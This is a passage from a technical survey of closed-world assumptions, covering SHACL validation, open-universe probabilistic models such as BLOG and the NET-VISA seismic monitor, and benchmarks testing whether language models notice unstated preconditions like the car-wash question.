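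Lutz and colleagues proved that this happens even in DL-Lite and EL, two description logics designed for fast reasoning. For any ontology in the main version of DL-Lite or in EL, and any choice of closed predicates, either every query of a standard type is tractable or at least one is coNP-complete. A program can quickly determine which. But the tractable cases are exactly those in which closing the predicates changes no answers, unless the data contradicts the ontology.

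The outlook is better for someone who needs only particular queries, because many of them remain easy to answer. Lutz and colleagues identified one useful class in DL-Lite. Queries in this class must return a value for everything they mention, so they can ask for pairs of patients together with the group they share, but not merely whether such a pair exists. The ontology must also not make an open property a special case of a closed one. For example, if only "treats" is closed, it cannot state that whoever operates on a patient also treats that patient. Lutz and colleagues advise closing predicates when the required queries stay tractable, because this can only add answers. Otherwise, one can leave the predicates open and miss some answers, or close them and accept slow queries.

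### Checking the record with SHACL

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, became a W3C standard in 2017. It works on RDF data, which consists of three-part statements such as "Ana, treatedBy, Ward7" that together form a graph. A shape is a set of conditions plus a target, which specifies the nodes of the graph that must meet them. For the hospital, the shape would target all members of Patient and have three conditions:

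- hasBloodType has a minimum count of 1
- every value of treatedBy belongs to the class Doctor
- hasMother has a maximum count of 1

A validator counts and compares what is in the graph, following the definitions in W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026). Ana fails all three conditions.

| Ana's record | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| no blood type | she has one, perhaps unnamed | violation: 0 values, at least 1 required |
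| treated by Ward7 | Ward7 is a doctor | violation: Ward7 is not recorded as a doctor |
| two mothers' names | both names refer to one woman | violation: 2 values, at most 1 allowed |

The validator's report identifies Ana and the condition behind each violation, so a clerk can correct the record. The report can also be a false alarm. If Maria and Mrs Lopez are the same person, the record is redundant but true, and the validator still reports a violation because it counts names rather than people.

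Bogaerts, Jakubowski and Van den Bussche (2021) argue that SHACL is a description logic and differs from OWL mainly in the role of the data. In OWL, the graph is a theory that many interpretations can make true, and the task is to find what holds in all of them. In SHACL, the graph is a single interpretation, and the task is to check whether the shapes hold in it. They add that SHACL closes the relations but not the domain. A shape can therefore target a patient called Bo who appears nowhere in the data, and the validator will report that Bo has no blood type.

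A validator can also pass a bad record because something is missing. If nobody recorded that Ana is a patient, the shape does not target her, so her record is never checked. The same happens if the record lists her as an inpatient but the statement that inpatients are patients is in a separate file. The 2026 draft recommends that validators have an option to look for such statements among the shapes as well as in the data. Bogaerts and colleagues tested three validators and found that all of them treated a reference to an undefined shape as a condition that every node meets. A misspelt shape name could therefore switch off a check without warning.

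### Inference before validation

Validators often need some inference. Suppose every person must have a name, and the data records a student's name under the property studentName. A validator that infers a name from studentName accepts the record, while one that doesn't reports a missing name. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt, 2026) points out that SHACL requires support only for subclasses. Two validators that both follow the standard can therefore disagree about the same data. A shapes file can specify the kind of inference it needs, and a validator that doesn't support it must then report a failure.

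Inference can also hide the errors that a shape should catch. If a reasoner applies the hospital's range axiom first, it adds the fact that Ward7 is a doctor, and the validator then finds a doctor where it expects one. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, who combine the two languages, add only the facts that the axioms make necessary before they validate the graph. John already has a pet, so he does not get a second one. But Ana has no recorded blood type, so the blood-type axiom adds an unnamed one and she passes the minimum-count check. A modeller who wants a check has to keep the matching axiom out of the inference step.

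*Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* presents SHAcOWL, a tool that builds the ontology's consequences into the shapes so that any standard validator can use them. In the student example, it changes the condition to "has a name or a student name". It does this once for each ontology and set of shapes, and doesn't need to repeat it when the data changes. In benchmarks, validating with the rewritten shapes was generally faster at finding violations than reasoning first and validating afterwards. Both methods give the same results, including unwelcome ones. In the hospital example, "is a doctor" would become "is a doctor or treats somebody", which every value of treatedBy satisfies, so validation would never find a violation of this constraint.

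SHAcOWL does not accept axioms that imply the existence of unnamed things, such as the one about blood types, because they can make the rewritten shapes exponentially large. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus present a method that allows these axioms. Its validation time grows only polynomially with the amount of data but can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology and shapes.

### Shapes that refer to themselves

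A shape can refer to other shapes, and these references can form a loop. Suppose a clinic counts as approved if an approved clinic vouches for it. Two clinics vouch for each other, and no other clinic vouches for either. This is the rule "p if p" again, and as in logic programming, whether the two clinics count as approved depends on the semantics.

Under the supported semantics, which resembles Clark's completion, an assignment that approves both clinics is consistent, and so is one that approves neither. Researchers usually combine this semantics with "brave" validation, in which data passes if at least one consistent assignment meets the targets, so both clinics pass. The stable and well-founded semantics require independent grounds for approval. *Fixpoint Semantics for Recursive SHACL* (2021) shows that under either of them, no node meets a shape whose only condition is that the node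 meets that same shape. Both clinics fail for the same reason.

The choice of semantics also affects computing time. Under the supported semantics, validation is NP-complete with recursion but takes polynomial time without it, according to *Consistent Query Answering over SHACL Constraints* (2024). Under the well-founded semantics, it takes polynomial time even with recursion, as *Shapes from Examples* (2026) notes. The difference is larger when comparing sets of shapes. A hospital replacing its shapes, for example, might want to know whether all data that passes the new ones would also pass the old ones. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2026) found in *Static Analysis of Recursive SHACL* that no algorithm can decide this in general under the supported or stable semantics, but that one can do so in exponential time under the well-founded semantics.

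W3C has not chosen between them. The August 2026 draft of SHACL 1.2 leaves recursion undefined, so a validator may handle it in any way or not run at all. According to the draft, later work, for example in W3C's community groups, is expected to define versions of SHACL in which recursion has a fixed meaning.

SHACL 1.2 is also behind schedule. The working group planned to move it to Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of standardisation, in January 2026, according to correspondence from Nicholas Car inviting comments, but the August version was still a Working Draft. It comes with a separate draft on inference rules, and the boundary between inference and validation has caused some confusion. W3C TAG's *WG Revision* (2026), a review by the consortium's architecture group, notes that a summary of one new feature mentioned built-in reasoning, while the specification seemed to leave reasoning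 to external systems.

### Which predicates to close

For each predicate, a modeller has to decide whether a missing fact counts as false, as a mistake in the record, or as unknown. The hospital can close the list of blood groups because that list is medically fixed. It can also close the assignment of patients to wards if staff cannot admit anyone without recording a ward. But Ana certainly has a blood type, so its absence from her record is a mistake. A SHACL minimum-count constraint will flag the omission without adding any conclusion about Ana.

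Allergies are the hardest of these cases. If the hospital closes hasAllergy, a program will infer from an empty field that Ana is not allergic to penicillin, although perhaps nobody asked her. If the predicate stays open, the program can infer that penicillin is safe for her only if somebody records that she is not allergic to it. A shape can require each patient's record to contain either an allergy or an entry stating that a nurse asked and the patient reported none. This catches the empty field, but if Ana's record lists an allergy to latex and omits one to penicillin, the record still satisfies the shape, and neither a validator nor a reasoner can detect the omission from the data.

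## Probability models with unknown objects

If a patient's record lists no penicillin allergy, a program could estimate how likely the allergy is from the share of patients who have it and how often nurses forget to ask. The program then doesn't have to treat an unrecorded fact as either false or simply unknown. But most probabilistic models begin with a fixed list of variables, which rules out any object or event the list doesn't cover.

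### What a fixed list leaves out

Suppose the robot's map names two doors, *front* and *street exit*, and its model has a variable for each that records whether it is locked. A probability distribution assigns a number to each of the four combinations, and the numbers add up to 1. No combination includes a third door, so the model gives a third door probability zero. Evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero. The fixed list therefore amounts to domain closure, which is why McCarthy's sea monster was missing from the sample space.

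A fixed list of objects usually comes with the unique names assumption. If each of two named doors is locked with probability 1/2, independently of the other, the robot calculates a 1/4 chance that both are locked. But suppose there is an even chance that the two names denote the same door. The probability that the robot faces only locked doors is then (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(1/4) = 3/8. The robot's estimate of its risk of being trapped is a third too low because it assumed that there were two doors.

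Some languages combine probabilities with predicates and general rules, but *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) observes that they typically still have a finite set of named individuals, fixed in advance. In a survey of these languages, Milch and Russell argued that a model should represent uncertainty about which objects exist, as well as about their properties.

### Balls in an urn

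Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) presented BLOG (Bayesian Logic), a language for writing probability models with unknown objects. Researchers call these open-universe models.

A BLOG model describes a random process that builds a possible world in steps. A number statement determines how many objects of a given type exist. In an example from *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013), the number of balls follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so every whole number is possible but numbers near 6 are most likely. Further statements can give each ball a colour and choose a ball for each draw. Objects can also generate other objects. In a model of air traffic, each aircraft could produce a random number of radar echoes.

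The balls have no visible labels, and the program receives only the color of each draw, so two blue draws may be of the same ball or different ones. Milch and colleagues showed that a BLOG model specifies exactly one probability distribution, even with no upper limit on the number of objects, if its dependencies meet certain conditions that exclude circular definitions.

For example, an urn might hold either one ball or two, with equal probability, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are blue. The urn could then contain one blue ball, two blue balls, or one blue ball and one green ball.

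| Balls in the urn | Balls drawn | Probability before the draws | Chance that both draws are blue | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | the same ball twice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/7 |
| two | the same ball twice | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2/7 |
| two | two different balls | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/7 |

The products add up to 7/16, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. For an urn with two balls, the chance of two blue draws is the average of 1/2 and 1/4, or 3/8, compared with 1/2 for an urn with one ball. Drawing blue twice therefore raises the probability of a single ball from 1/2 to 4/7, and the probability that both draws picked the same ball from 3/4 to 6/7.

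More blue draws raise the probability that the urn holds a single ball, but never above 2/3, because an urn with two blue balls produces the same observations as an urn with one.

If the observer never mistakes a colour, drawing one blue ball and one green ball means there must be two balls. Ferris, in the course presentation *BLOG*, describes a version in which each observation is wrong with probability 0.2. After one blue and one green draw, the probability that the small urn holds only one ball would then still be about 44%, because one of the observations could be wrong.

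The small urn model is still closed in one respect because it assumes at most two balls, so the probability of three stays at zero regardless of the draws. Using a Poisson distribution for the number of balls removes that limit.

### Searching worlds of different sizes

With three cases, a program can add up the possibilities. If the number of balls follows a Poisson distribution, there are infinitely many. Even with a fixed set of observations, there can be too many ways to group them by the object they refer to for a program to list them all. Three observations can be grouped in 5 ways, 10 observations in 115,975 ways, and 20 observations in more than 50 trillion.

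Programs therefore often sample possible worlds. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, the program starts from one complete world and repeatedly proposes a change, such as merging two objects into one. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the time it spends in each world proportional to that world's probability, given the evidence. If the program spends 57% of its time in worlds with one ball, it estimates the probability of one ball at 57%.

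In an open universe, a change can also alter which variables exist. Splitting one ball into two creates a second colour variable, and the program must propose a value for it. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues wrote in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012) that general-purpose methods for such models were far less efficient than methods for more restricted models. They adapted Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time, to partial worlds that contain different sets of variables. Their method ran much faster than existing ones on several test problems.

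*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) takes the names in a knowledge base and adds a few generic ones as placeholders for objects that it does not mention. The number of generic names equals the deepest nesting of "for all" and "there exists" in any formula in the knowledge base, so a rule about every pair of doors needs two. Adding no generic names gives domain closure. With the right number, the program has a finite set of cases to work through even though the universe is open.

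### Which citations refer to the same paper?

Citation databases have to work out how many distinct papers their inconsistent references describe. Pasula, Marthi and colleagues reported in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching* that the search engine Citeseer listed more than 100 distinct AI textbooks by Russell and Norvig from around 1995, based on roughly 1,000 citations. Most were the same book with different formatting and misprints.

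Their model generates papers and authors, then generates citations as imperfect copies. A paper has a true title and true authors. A citation may drop or change letters, abbreviate first names and put the parts in a different order. The number of papers is uncertain, and each paper is equally likely to be cited before the program has any information about it. If there are *n* papers and *k* citations, the probability of a particular grouping of the citations into *m* papers is

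n! / (n − m)! × 1 / nᵏ

For two draws from an urn with two balls, *n* and *k* are both 2, and the formula gives a probability of 1/2 that both draws picked the same ball (*m* = 1), as in the table above.

The program samples worlds by taking two groups of citations, redistributing their members at random and proposing new values for the true titles and names. Most pairs of groups have nothing in common, so the program first quickly compares their words to find pairs worth trying.

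Pasula and colleagues tested the program on four sets of machine-learning citations that people had already grouped by paper. The sets ranged from 295 citations of 199 papers to 514 citations of 296 papers. The program recovered between 93% and 97% of the groups perfectly, whereas a method that compares phrases recovered between 79% and 94%.

The program also grouped most citations of the Russell and Norvig textbook correctly. However, when several citations shared the same unlikely errors, it treated them as citations of a separate book. The model assumed that each citation acquires its errors independently, which made a second book a better explanation than a repeated coincidence. But authors copy references from one another, including the mistakes. Pasula and colleagues suggested adding a "copied from" attribute. The model allowed for any number of books, but a person had to notice that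 it left out copying.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The largest application of these models is monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. A global network of sensors records vibrations and sends the recordings to a data centre in Vienna, which has to work out what events caused them. Nobody knows in advance how many events there were or which signals came from the same one. Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* explains that a program called NET-VISA treats this as an open-universe problem.

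*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) presents the design and the main tests. The data centre's existing software missed nearly a third of the seismic events of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Up to 90% of the signals that stations detected were false, so analysts had to correct the results by hand.

NET-VISA's model generates events at an average rate of 4.6 per hour, each with a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude of at least 2. An event sends out up to 14 types of wave, and the model gives the probability that each station detects each type. The model also generates false signals and the echoes that often follow real signals.

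The program looks for the single most likely explanation of the signals. It first treats them all as noise or echoes, then traces signals back to possible sources and proposes events there. It moves signals between events, adjusts each event's location, time and magnitude, and deletes any event that explains the signals worse than noise would. It also takes into account stations that detected nothing, which the older location methods ignored. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a wave from a proposed event but recorded nothing, the event becomes ten times less likely relative to noise.

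Arora and colleagues trained the model on two and a half months of data and tested it on a separate week from March 2009. The analysts' final list for that week contained 832 events.

| Magnitude | Events | Found by the earlier system | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 to 4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
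| all | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events without reporting more false ones. Some of the events it reported that seemed false were real ones that the analysts had missed. In the continental United States, where a denser network had recorded 132 events, NET-VISA found 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% in the analysts' list.

The data centre then ran its own evaluation with different matching rules. Over three months in 2012, NET-VISA matched 6,814 of the 7,898 events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin, while the earlier system matched 5,921.

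The model assumes that events occur independently, which is false after a large earthquake. Near the site of the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, aftershocks came at five times the normal rate for the whole Earth. NET-VISA still matched 862 of 1,078 events in the first day or so, compared with 747 for the earlier system, although it needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up. A false assumption in a probabilistic model distorts the probabilities it computes, but plentiful data can sometimes outweigh the distortion, whereas a false axiom can make a logical theory inconsistent.

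NET-VISA now also handles sound in water and air. In 2025 a CTBTO working group accepted a plan to make NET-VISA's list of events the new starting point for analysts' reviews (CTBTO, 2026).

The approved version of NET-VISA learns its probabilities from a much longer record. NET-VISA had previously retrained every week, and experts worried that an error during training could disrupt operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes efforts to use five to ten years of data instead. The paper reports that in a test covering about eight weeks, the longer record slightly raised the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA matched, from 77.0% to 78.0%. A ten-year average will be slower to reflect a lasting change at a station, but the model will behave more consistently from week to week.

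### Absent facts in databases

A probabilistic database attaches a probability to each stored fact. A program that collects facts from the web might store "c teaches C" with probability 0.8 because the source is unreliable. In the standard version, any fact not stored has probability zero, which is a numerical form of Reiter's closed-world assumption.

Teacher d appears in no row of Reiter's school database, so a standard probabilistic database gives a probability of zero that d teaches A, B or C. In 2016, İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck proposed letting each fact missing from the database have any probability between zero and a chosen bound, so the answer to a query becomes a range.

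Suppose the bound is 0.1 and the three absent facts are independent. If all three have probability zero, the chance that d teaches at least one student is also zero. If each has probability 0.1, all three are false with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance that d teaches at least one student is 0.271. The probability that d teaches nobody therefore lies between 0.729 and 1, whereas the closed-world database would treat it as certain.

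The range can become too wide to be useful. In Reiter's larger school, with 2,000 students, the upper end for a teacher with no recorded students is almost exactly 1. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) studies constraints that narrow the open world. If the school knows that the expected number of students missing from d's record is at most 0.5, the upper end falls to about 0.41. But the school has to get both that figure and the bound of 0.1 from outside the table. An absent row, unlike a null, doesn't show that anything is missing.

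The 2016 proposal also keeps a fixed, finite set of individuals, so it can allow for an unrecorded fact about d but not for a fifth teacher. Martin Grohe and Peter Lindner extended the idea to infinitely many possible individuals in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) and *Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020). The same bound can then no longer be the probability of every absent fact. If d taught each of infinitely many possible students with an independent probability of 0.1, d would almost certainly have infinitely many students. The probabilities have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. For example, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, so the chance of at least one unrecorded student is at most 0.2. The modeller therefore has to decide which unrecorded facts are less likely than others.

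### Unknown kinds of thing

Open-universe models let the number and identities of objects vary, but a person still chooses the types of object and the relations between them, as in probabilistic databases. The urn can hold any number of balls, but a red ball is impossible if the model has only blue and green. Similarly, an open-universe model of the robot's building could include an unknown number of doors and wedges, yet assign zero probability to a sofa behind the front door.

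An "other" category can help a model handle cases that its data lacks. The citation model drew 90% of authors' names from a US census list and built the remaining 10% letter by letter, so it could handle a surname that the census lacked. NET-VISA places most events near past earthquakes, but it spreads one in every thousand (about one every nine days, at 4.6 events per hour) uniformly over the Earth's surface to allow for an explosion where nothing has happened before.

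Both categories work because the modeller already knew what form a new case would take. An unfamiliar surname is still a string of letters, and an unexpected explosion still happens somewhere on Earth. Obstacles to an action share no such form. The robot's programmer could add a type called "other obstacle" and give each door a 2% chance of having one. Unlike circumscription, this would keep the chance of failure above zero, so the robot might plan a second way out.

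The programmer would still have to specify how an unknown obstacle behaves. If obstacles at two doors are independent, the chance that both doors are blocked is 0.04%. If a single cause, such as a warped building frame, always blocks both doors, the chance is 2%. The programmer cannot tell from the category alone which figure is right, but could estimate the chance from past failures, as in Tenenberg and Weber's method, if the causes of those failures stay about as common.

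Some proposals for safe AI use a set of probability distributions, which avoids choosing a single number. The open-world database works this way, since each choice of probabilities for the absent facts gives a different distribution. The robot's programmer could put the chance of an unknown obstacle anywhere between 0 and 5%, and the robot would conclude that an otherwise clear door opens with a probability of at least 95%. This is more cautious than a single estimate, but it is false if the real chance of an obstacle is 20%. If every distribution in the set covers only worlds with locks and wedges, they all give the sofa probability zero.

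## Can language models supply the missing preconditions?

McCarthy's programs knew only what somebody had typed in about boats. A large language model learns from a vast body of human writing, much of it by people who take leaks, oars and blocked doors for granted. Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, give the example of a planner without the rule that a container must be upright before anyone pours from it. They hope a language model can supply such rules on demand, so that nobody has to write them all in advance.

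### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The mistake is closer to the qualification problem than to the frame problem, with which readers connected it, because the car's presence at the car wash is an unstated precondition of washing it.

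In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question once, and 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving.

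A model can give the right answer without recognising that the car has to be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on its first attempt, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked for subtler cases by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly seven open-weight models favoured each answer. Distance should make no difference, since the car always has to be there, but the models treated this strict precondition as one consideration among several. Their preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and making the destination a car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For six models, this shift was too small to make them favour driving at short distances, and they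 switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

### Taking the constraint away

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 everyday scenarios, each in four versions. For the car wash, the versions would be roughly as follows:

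- The constraint applies but nobody mentions it: the user wants to wash the car.
- The constraint is gone: the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.
- The constraint applies and an extra sentence states it: the car has to be at the car wash.
- The constraint applies and the extra sentence is neutral filler.

The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models, from data collected in May 2026.

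| Model | Constraint unstated | Constraint removed | Constraint stated | Filler added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 |

Seven models often respected a constraint that no longer applied, which is like recommending driving to buy the gift card. Li, Krishnan and Padman call this over-activation. The seven were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B more often made the opposite mistake, under-activation, by missing a constraint that did apply. The remaining five (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4.2, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) made both mistakes at similar rates. Adding a sentence that stated the constraint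 helped much more than adding filler, so the benefit came from the sentence's content.

A test that includes only the first version would reward over-activation, since a model that always drives gets the car wash right.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman investigated whether the models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal states of two open-weight models whether the constraint applied. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

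They then ran each model on the version that states the constraint, copied part of the model's internal state, and inserted it while the model processed the version that leaves the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average, but had little effect when the constraint was removed. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. They concluded that the models represent the constraint but don't reliably use it to choose an answer.

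The experiment on Qwen3-14B is good evidence that the information can change the answer once it is present in the right form. The classifier is weaker evidence because it could be picking up differences in wording. The scenarios come from an earlier benchmark by the same group, in which the two versions of a scenario differ in length by about ten words on average.

Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 objected properly to 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 to 45.5%, the best results among 12 models. Requests with missing prerequisites were the hardest kind overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 30.3% of them. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary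 use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had already failed. They also went back to cases in which four models had noticed the problem but helped anyway. Asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model was right in more than 90% of these cases.

### Asking for a list

A model that knows a precondition may still fail to use it, so Li, Krishnan and Padman had ten models list the necessary conditions before answering. This raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points when the constraint applied and lowered it by about 42 when it didn't. The models mentioned the constraint in nearly every answer, whether or not it was relevant.

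The small gain is more believable than the large loss. A language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers with a prompt from the group's earlier benchmark, which shows the grader the hidden constraint. *The Model Says Walk* reports that seeing the constraint can badly mislead a grader. In scenarios where the constraint no longer applied, another grader, GPT-5.4, marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when it was given the constraint. Without it, GPT-5.4 graded every answer correctly. The study by Li, Krishnan and Padman also contains an impossible accuracy of −0.02 in one of its tables.

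*The Model Says Walk* avoids the problem by having models choose between two labelled options. It also uses 100 new pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. Human raters confirmed that each edit reverses the right choice. On these pairs, asking for preconditions made little difference to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1 or GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4 changed the most. It applied constraints that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often and was no better at noticing real ones.

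Over-activation still occurred in the better test but was milder. In tests of July 2026 versions of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the constraint every time it applied and 18% of the time when it didn't, compared with 10% for the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two cases slightly better than the raters did. Models still had trouble when an object had to be present. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

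Other prompts have worked better on narrower tests. Wu and colleagues found that telling two models to check whether a task was feasible substantially increased the number of impossible requests they caught. But every request in that benchmark is impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the same instruction makes models object to feasible ones. The gains can also shrink when the instructions are part of a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a structured prompt, but in at most 30% of trials when the same instructions were inside a longer prompt written for a commercial product.

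### When the preconditions are in the prompt

A planner also has to apply preconditions correctly once it has them. Wu and Liu (*ProRAC*, 2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 descriptions of simple worlds, including the preconditions and effects of every action. Their method has the model work through the actions one at a time, checking each action's preconditions and updating a description of the world. This often improved accuracy, and all three models scored 100% on one set of short block-stacking problems.

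Wu and Liu reviewed the remaining errors and found that models sometimes failed to recognise that a listed precondition was already satisfied. Models, especially GPT-4o-mini, also added preconditions that weren't listed. Both errors make a possible action look impossible. Wu and Liu connect them with the qualification problem, but the worlds in their tests are closed by design, so any added precondition is a mistake. In a real building, an added precondition might be a useful warning about an obstacle such as a sofa.

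Models that have to act tend to err in the other direction. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden formal model. They chose older models without built-in extended reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite). The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, while the best agent that acted step by step solved 40%.

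The agents could inspect the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Most of their failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold, although the instructions available to them described those preconditions. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, for example because a delivery needed a truck in a city that had none. The agents recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts at those tasks. They wrongly declared a task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts at the solvable ones.

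### The strongest models of late 2026

Two newer benchmarks test related abilities in much stronger models. *EnigmaForge* (September 2026) hides a problem in a story and checks whether a model reconstructs the facts and takes the required action without being asked. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time and did no better when asked the question explicitly. GPT-6 Sol succeeded 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 22.0% of the time, although it was second best at reconstructing the facts. A model could also score low because it notices the problem but waits for instructions.

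*FDE-Gym* (2026), from October, measures how well models deliver work for a sponsor, with and without being given the constraints on it.

| Model | Constraints given | Constraints withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 0.39 |

These scores show that the best models can often act on an unstated condition, but that they still perform considerably worse when they have to find the constraints themselves. The scores are not comparable with those for the car wash or the planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best on one benchmark and worst of these three on the other, so neither score is a general measure of common sense.

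### Checking a model's suggestions

Some systems use a language model to propose preconditions and a planner or simulator to test them. In *PSALM-V* (2025), by Zhu, Chai and colleagues, a robot starts with the names of its actions but no description of when they work or what they do. GPT-4o guesses the preconditions and effects and proposes a plan, which the robot tries. If an action fails, GPT-4o suggests a reason and revises its guesses.

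The system attaches a degree of belief to each guess. A new guess usually starts at 1. It falls to 0.8 if the next round does not repeat it, and to 0.66 if the next round produces the opposite guess. These beliefs determine how likely each guess is to appear in the next formal description, which the system passes to the classical planner Fast Downward. The process repeats until a plan reaches the goal.

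On ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of 74%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 37% by planning directly, and the specialised system RoboGPT reached 60%. When GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the formal description in one attempt, with no testing, the planner never succeeded. Claude's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the correct description, but a single wrong precondition can prevent a planner from reaching its goal.

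The testing can't reveal a missing precondition that always happens to hold in the simulator, because leaving it out never makes a plan fail. If no simulated door ever has a wedge under it, the finished description can omit wedges and still produce successful plans.

Bachner and Gamliel first run a classical planner on a handwritten description. In one test, they deleted the action that starts a microwave, and the planner found no plan for heating a bowl of soup. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified the missing action and proposed a plan that used it. In another test, the planner's plan for fetching a beer left the fridge open because closing it was not part of the goal. Claude added a step to close it.

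If the planner finds a plan, the language model checks whether it neglects other goals, for example by leaving a mess, but not whether it will work. The system then stores the approved plan and reuses it whenever the recorded starting state and goal are the same. A robot that left through the front door yesterday would get the same plan today, even if somebody had since put a wedge under the door, unless the recorded state included the wedge.

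### Naming an obstacle and ruling out the rest

The robot's programmer can ask a language model what could stop an unlocked door from opening, and the model may well mention the sofa that the programmer forgot. The programmer can then confirm that a sofa on the far side blocks a door and add a rule for it. This is an advance on McCarthy's situation, in which somebody had to think of every obstacle unaided. Stronger models will probably get better at suggesting obstacles.

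To prove that the door opens, the robot also needs the premise that nothing outside the list is blocking the door. A longer list makes this premise more plausible but does not prove it, and neither does a model's statement that the list is complete. The benchmarks cannot test for completeness, because each scenario has a constraint that its author had in mind. A model could identify all of these constraints and still miss an obstacle that the author had not thought of.

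Running a planner on the finished list does not solve this problem. In the microwave test, Fast Downward correctly found no way to heat the soup under the description it was given, although a person in the kitchen could have done so by pressing the start button.

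## Default closure and over-approximation in safety proofs

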